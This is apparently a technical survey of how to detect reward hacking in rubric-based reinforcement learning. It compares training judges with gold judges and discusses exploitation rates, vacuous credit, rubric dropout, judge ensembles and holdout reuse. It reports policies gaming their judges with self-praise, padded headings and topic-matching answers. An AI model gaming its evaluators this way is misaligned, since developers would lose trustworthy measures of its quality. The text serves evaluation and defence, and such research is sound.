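Some revisions measure an existing goal more accurately. If developers discover that a model praises itself and add a criterion against it, that criterion belongs in the true reward for every round, including earlier ones, because they never wanted self-praise. A model from the first round may then turn out to have hacked its rubric, even though nobody noticed at the time.

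Other revisions replace the goal. Suppose a company trains an assistant to explain things fully, then moves it to a phone app and decides that answers should stay under 100 words. The next model gives shorter, less complete answers. These are worse by the old goal, but this isn't reward hacking, because the model is doing what the developers now want. The evaluator should report that the model got worse by the old goal and better by the new one, and give the reason for the change.

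The distinction is hardest to make when the new criteria come from the model's own answers. Rezaei and colleagues want their method to discover good qualities that nobody had thought to ask for, and people do sometimes recognise what they want only when they see it. But the same process could turn a policy's habits into criteria. If a model has drifted towards long lists with many headings, the comparing model may add a criterion for good organisation. The score then rises because the rubric has changed to reward what the model already does. Someone other than the policy and its judge has to decide whether users wanted the headings.

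Judging each round by the true reward that applied at the time is too lenient, because no round could count as hacking if its judge matched that reward exactly. In the example of the three drafts, if each judge's score is the true goal while that judge is in use, both revisions are real improvements, but the author still ends up with an essay that is worse than the first draft by both standards. An evaluator can find that loss only by applying at least one of the standards to the whole sequence.

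## Measuring whether the score and the goal have come apart

Every definition of reward hacking refers to a true reward that developers usually can't observe, so an evaluator has to estimate it. A practical procedure has six steps:

1. Before training, choose a gold judge that will take no part in the optimisation, and set aside test questions that training will not use.
2. At fixed intervals, save the policy and have it answer the test questions.
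3. Have the training judge and the gold judge score the same answers with the same rubric.
4. Plot both scores over the course of training.
5. Break the difference between them down by criterion.
6. Read some of the answers, especially those on which the judges disagree.

Training on a fixed rubric is a good test of this procedure because it combines many criteria into one score and relies on a judge, while the proxy stays the same throughout.

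### Two curves from one training run

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with GRPO on medical and science rubrics. GPT-4o-mini graded every answer during training. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and a gold judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policy's answers to test questions. The gold judge cost 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini, which made it too expensive to use at every step. The medical test was HealthBench-Hard, which has 1,000 questions with rubrics written by physicians.

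With an 8-billion-parameter model, the gold score and the training judge's score on medical questions both rose at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2 percent near step 240 and then declined, while the judge's score rose to 72 percent. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 points. On science questions, the gold score fell from a peak of 67.5 percent to about 46 percent by step 600.

The test rubrics shared no criteria with the training rubrics, so the rising curve shows the training judge's verdicts on new questions, not the exact reward that training optimised. To apply Opryshko and colleagues' definition strictly, an evaluator should also check that the reward on the training rubrics was still rising when the gold score fell.

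### Bias, gap and decline

A judge that always scores too generously does no harm to training, because it raises every answer's score by the same amount. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the judge's score as

score = true reward + bias + noise.

They define reward hacking as a period when the average bias rises while the average true reward falls or stays the same. Three invented runs, without noise, show the difference:

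| Run | True quality at steps 0, 200, 400 | Bias | Training judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant bias | 40, 50, 60 | 15, 15, 15 | 55, 65, 75 |
| Growing bias, rising quality | 40, 50, 55 | 15, 20, 25 | 55, 70, 80 |
| Growing bias, falling quality | 40, 50, 45 | 15, 25, 40 | 55, 75, 85 |

The training judge's score rises by at least 20 points in every run, so it can't be used to distinguish them. The gap between that score and an accurate gold judge's score would widen in both runs with growing bias, but the gold score would fall only in the run where quality falls. That decline is a hacking update, but it doesn't meet Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking, because the final model is still better than the initial one. If quality had stayed at 50 after step 200, Wang, Hao and colleagues would count the run as hacking, but Opryshko and colleagues would not.

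If the gold judge is always 10 points too harsh, its scores in the run with falling quality are 30, 40 and 35. The gap is 10 points wider at every step, but the gold score still falls by 5 at the end. Yang and colleagues therefore interpret the direction of the gold curve, not the size of the gap.

Their argument fails if the gold judge's error changes during training. Suppose the gold judge marks down long answers, and the model whose quality is rising starts to write them after step 200. An error of −10 at step 400 would make the gold scores 40, 50 and 45, the same scores an accurate judge would give the run with falling quality. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the curves can't rule this out, so they also looked at individual criteria and at the answers.

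### Which criteria the judge gets wrong

At step 600, both judges marked each criterion as met or not met. The table shows the results for the 8-billion-parameter model as percentages of the criteria. It excludes criteria with negative weights, so the figures differ from the overall scores.

| Training | Training judge accepts | Gold judge accepts | Only training judge accepts | Only gold judge accepts |
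|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, full rubric | 87.7 | 48.7 | 41.5 | 2.5 |
| Medical, 50% dropout | 87.1 | 52.3 | 37.9 | 3.1 |
| Science, full rubric | 89.5 | 46.0 | 43.4 | 0.1 |
| Science, 50% dropout | 88.3 | 53.4 | 34.7 | 0.1 |

The gap between the two acceptance rates equals the fourth column minus the fifth, apart from rounding, so a bad judge can still produce a gap of zero. If the training judge alone accepted 20 percent of the criteria and the gold judge alone accepted another 20 percent, the rates would match even though the judges disagreed on 40 percent of the criteria. Here, almost all the disagreements were over criteria that the training judge accepted and the gold judge rejected.

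In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how much training adds to such errors. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science rubrics, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge. Their gold judge was a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. At each checkpoint, they took the criteria that the training judge accepted but had not accepted 25 steps earlier. The *exploitation rate* is the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel members reject.

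With GPT-4o-mini, this rate rose from 39 to 65 percent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 percent on science questions. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent on medical questions and between 19 and 28 percent on science questions, with no upward trend. The two judges made similar kinds of mistakes, but GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, inferred claims that the answers never made, or accepted answers that matched only the general topic.

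The error rate among newly accepted criteria can rise while the number of errors falls. If the newly accepted criteria fell from 1,000 to 200 per interval and the wrong ones among them from 390 to 130, the rate would rise from 39 to 65 percent even though training added fewer errors. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for safety judges, where the share of harmful answers that get past the judge can rise while their number falls. An evaluator should report both the rate and the number.

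HealthBench scores provided a separate check on the medical models. The score of the model trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B kept improving. The decline is evidence of a hacking update, because the training judge's score was still rising. But the model still scored higher than the base policy, so it had not hacked its reward by Laidlaw and colleagues' standard.

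### When the rubric is at fault

Even a judge that applied the rubric perfectly would give high scores to bad answers if the rubric left out what was wrong with them. To find such failures, Mahmoud and colleagues had the same panel compare the trained model with the base model, once with the rubric and once without it. When GPT-OSS-120B was the training judge, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of medical questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the base model on 78.4 percent when it didn't.

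On a seven-point scale, the panel without the rubric rated the trained model 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance, 2.91 lower for conciseness and 1.02 lower for overall quality. The rubrics help to explain why, since about 90 percent of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9 percent depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. It is easier to list what an answer should include than every way it could go wrong. This evidence is correlational, because nobody retrained the model with more weight on avoiding errors.

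This model improved if the true reward is the panel's rubric score. If the true reward is instead the panel's overall rating, the model fell below the base policy and meets Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking, provided that the training score correlated with that rating on the base model's answers. The rubric scores have somewhat better support, since Mahmoud and colleagues checked the panel against human experts criterion by criterion. That check is weaker evidence that experts would share the panel's overall preferences.

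The same experiments included a warning sign that needs no outside judge, the *self-internalization gap*. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the evaluator measures how much less likely the same policy would be to write them without the rubric. The gap shrinks as the policy learns to do unprompted what the rubric asks for. Within each run, this measure had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's rubric score, and it reached its best value within 100 steps of when the panel's score did. But it kept improving in the medical run where the panel without the rubric preferred the base model. The measure can help evaluators decide when to stop training on a rubric, but it can't detect worse performance on a goal that the rubric omits.

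### Reading and editing the answers

Reading the late answers in Yang and colleagues' experiment supported the gold judge's verdict on them, which could have been wrong. Many were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every late science answer reached the length limit.

Editing an answer can test a judge more directly. In an example from *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026), a patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent operation and whether the schedule depends on the region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model only remarks that guidelines differ between regions, yet the judge marks the criterion as met. Fan and Yoon call this credit for missing content *vacuous credit*.

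They took 1,000 answers that a judge had accepted during training and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met a particular criterion, leaving general statements in place. As a control, GPT-5.5 deleted general statements and kept the content that met the criterion. The table shows how often the judge still accepted the answers as meeting the criterion.

| Training judge | Required content deleted | General statements deleted |
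|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, deleting the content that a criterion asked for made only 11 points more difference than deleting irrelevant remarks. This result depends on GPT-5.5 having removed all of the required content, which an evaluator can check by reading a sample. By itself, the test shows only that the judge can be fooled. When Fan and Yoon trained a model against each of these judges in a separate experiment, the training reward rose while scores from three stronger judges fell. Their remedy scores each criterion by the lowest of three ratings: whether the answer meets it, whether the required content is present, and whether there is evidence to support it.

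### Experiments where the truth is known

Researchers can avoid doubts about the gold judge by building a known error into the training score. Wang, Hao and colleagues added a bonus of 0.5 to an ordinary judge's score whenever an answer had a chosen feature, and treated the ordinary score as the true reward. They tested four features on two datasets with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model: certain words, self-praise, a blessing and a fixed format. Hacking occurred in six of the eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. It started earlier when the feature was already more common in good answers, perhaps because training reinforced the feature and answer quality together.

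The measured starting point of reward hacking depends on the thresholds chosen, and in one run it ranged from step 301 to step 443. The researchers looked for a wide gap between the two scores and frequent use of the feature among high-scoring answers. With a fixed bonus, the average gap is 0.5 times the share of answers with the feature, so the two criteria measure nearly the same thing. Both can be met while the true reward is still rising.

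Benchmark scores after training again show how much the base policy matters. On HealthBench, the base model scored 42.8, and ordinary training without the bonus raised this to 47.4. The model that learned self-praise scored 36.1, which is worse than no training. The models that learned to use certain words or blessings scored 44.4 and 43.2, better than the base model but worse than they would have scored without the flawed judge.

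Maths problems have known answers, so an evaluator can measure accuracy without a gold judge. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Haosen Wang (2026) trained two small Qwen models against judges that were not given the correct answers, testing 12 combinations of model and judge. In one combination, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 57 to 91 percent while accuracy fell from 33 to 25 percent. No combination improved accuracy by more than 4 percentage points on problems held back from training.

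The judges may explain only part of this lack of progress. When Haosen Wang trained both models on correctness itself, the larger model gained 5.4 points, so the judges had probably held it back. The smaller model gained only 2.2 points, which could be chance. For that model, flat accuracy alone is not evidence against a judge, although a clear fall is.

How a model chooses its words can also change the result. After 50 training steps with one judge, the larger model's accuracy had risen by 23 points when it sampled words at random from its distribution, but by only 3.5 points, within the margin of error, when it always took the most likely word. Training had mostly concentrated probability on answers that the model already favoured. These two ways of choosing words are different policies under the formal definitions, so an evaluator should test the one that people will use.

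A judge's size was a poor predictor of how easily it was fooled. Among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the rate of accepting wrong answers rose by 37 percent of the gap between its starting value and 100 percent for a Qwen judge, 67 percent for a Llama judge and 85 percent for an OLMo judge. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training were fooled less, with a rank correlation of −0.69 across the 12 combinations. The experiment was too small to separate the effect of this initial ability from the effect of the difference in ability between judge and policy.

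### Does dropping criteria help?

Yang and colleagues also tested a way to reduce the decline. At each training step, their method leaves out a random fraction of a rubric's criteria, always keeping at least three, so a trick that satisfies one criterion earns a reward only some of the time. It scores all 16 answers to a question on the same remaining criteria, which keeps their scores comparable.

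The mathematics gives some support to this idea. If each criterion is dropped with probability f, an answer's average lead over the rest of its group shrinks by the factor 1 − f, whatever the lead consists of. GRPO cancels such a common factor when it divides by the standard deviation. The variance of the lead is

f(1 − f) × (sum of the squared leads on each criterion).

When f is 0.5, a lead of 4 points on a single criterion has a standard deviation of 2, while a lead of 1 point on each of four criteria has a standard deviation of 1. Training therefore gets a noisier signal from an answer whose lead depends on one criterion. Yang and colleagues treat this as motivation and do not claim to have established the mechanism.

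The table shows average gold scores between steps 400 and 600, in percent.

| Model size | Test | No dropout | 30% dropout | 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | Medical | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8 billion | Science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | Medical | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4 billion | Science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | Medical | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7 billion | Science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

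Dropout mostly slowed the decline. The largest model's best medical score was 31.2 percent without dropout and 31.5 percent with half the criteria dropped, so stopping at the peak without dropout would have worked about as well. On science questions with 50 percent dropout, the gold score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. Dropping 60 percent of the medical criteria gave a slightly worse result than dropping none.

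Most settings had only one training run, which makes small differences hard to trust. Two medical runs of the 4-billion-parameter model with 50 percent dropout averaged 26.2 and 23.1 percent, and the second was no better than the run without dropout. The largest model's science gains are more convincing because they are about twice the difference between those two runs.

Many rubrics contain near-duplicate criteria, which makes dropping criteria at random less effective. Dropping each of three near-duplicates independently with probability 0.5 removes all three only 12.5 percent of the time, while dropping them as a block removes them half the time. In Yang and colleagues' main comparisons, dropping near-duplicates as a block gave higher gold scores at every model size on both tests, by 0.8 to 2.8 points.

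### What several judges add

Using several judges protects against errors that only some of them make. If k judges have equally large errors with variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ, the error of their average score has variance

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k).

Averaging five judges' scores reduces the error variance by 80 percent if the judges' errors are independent, but by only 40 percent if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, no number of judges could reduce the variance by more than half. Optimisation makes the problem worse, because the policy moves towards answers that all the judges overrate.

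Early results were encouraging. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models that differed only in their random seeds and tested them in a set-up like Gao and colleagues'. They scored each answer by the average of the five models' scores, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. With best-of-n sampling, the lowest score and the disagreement penalty both prevented overoptimisation, even when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. The plain average did not prevent it with those noisy labels. In reinforcement learning, the two cautious methods also needed a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed one 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

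Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion with human preference data. They trained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, built reward models from them, and used best-of-n sampling to choose summaries. With a single reward model, an evaluator preferred the chosen summary to an ordinary one 85.3 percent of the time. The rate was 87.3 percent with five reward models built on the same language model, and 90 percent with five built on different ones.

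But even the reward models in the more varied group shared errors. About 8 percent of the assistant answers in the preference data were lists, and after reinforcement learning about half of the model's answers were. Summaries doubled in length. All five reward models rewarded these features, so combining their scores didn't remove the incentive. The choice of gold judge also matters, because an evaluator trained on the same preference data as the reward models found less reward hacking than a separate language model that wasn't trained on those data.

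Later researchers have reduced the computation that ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes methods that share most weights between reward models or average several models' weights into one. If shared pretraining already makes errors more alike, sharing weights could increase the overlap. Models from different companies can also make the same errors. Lee and colleagues found that safety classifiers missed many of the same harmful answers as a commercial judge, far more than they would by chance. In Haosen Wang's experiment, wrong answers that fooled a Qwen judge with 1.5 billion parameters rarely fooled a Llama judge, but some that fooled Qwen judges with 3 or 7 billion parameters also fooled the Llama judge. A panel's agreement is therefore good evidence only if its members have been shown to fail on different answers.

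### When the gold judge becomes part of the optimisation

A gold judge can lose its independence even if its scores never enter the training reward. If developers try 30 versions of a model and release the one with the highest gold score, they are doing best-of-n selection with the gold judge as the proxy. If all 30 are equally good and each measurement has an independent random error of 1 point, the winner will appear about 2 points better than it is. The same happens when developers use the gold curve to choose a checkpoint, a dropout rate or a new rubric.

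Statisticians have studied this problem for data that analysts set aside to test their models. Dwork and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed a *reusable holdout*. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, compares a model's score on the training data with its score on the holdout data. If the two are close, it reports only the training score. Otherwise it reports the holdout score with some random noise, and uses up one unit of a fixed budget. If the budget is B, the noise level σ and the number of holdout examples n, replacing one example changes the probability of any set of reports by a factor of at most

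exp(2B/(σn)).

With a budget of 10 and a noise level of 0.05, this factor is about 1.49 for 1,000 examples and 1.04 for 10,000. The reports then reveal so little about any one example that analysts can't easily overfit their models to it.

Machine learning competitions have the same problem, because participants can submit many times and adjust their models to the leaderboard's hidden data. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a leaderboard that reports a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a clear margin. This hides the small random differences that participants could exploit. Participants can weaken this protection by opening several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the amount of hidden data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Several teams tuning their models against the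 same gold judge would create a similar problem.

Both methods protect against overfitting to a particular sample of questions, but not against an error that the gold judge makes on every sample. If the judge overrates confident answers, developers who repeatedly select for its score will end up with confident models, and testing on new questions with the same judge will not reveal the mistake. It is safer to reserve a set of questions and a separate evaluator, preferably people, for a single test at the end. Developers should also record how often they used the gold judge and which decisions depended on it.

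### Which definition each measurement supports

The measurements are evidence for different claims, and most need a further condition before they support a finding of reward hacking.

| Measurement | What it can support | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| The gap between training and gold scores widens | The training judge increasingly overrates the policy | That the true reward fell |
| The training score rises and the gold score falls between two checkpoints | A hacking update, and so a hackable pair | That the policy is worse than the base policy |
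| The gold score ends below the base policy's | Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, if the two scores correlate on the base policy's answers | When the decline began, or whether the judge caused it |
| More criteria are wrongly accepted | Which of the judge's errors the policy benefits from | That the answers became worse overall |
| A criterion is still accepted after deletion of the required content | A flaw in the judge | That training exploited the flaw |
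| Judges prefer the trained model only when they use the rubric | A goal missing from the rubric, if the true reward includes it | That the training judge misapplied the rubric |

Each entry about the true reward assumes that the gold judge ranks the policies correctly. A long series of checkpoints without a hacking update doesn't prove that the two rewards are unhackable, because the next training step may produce one.
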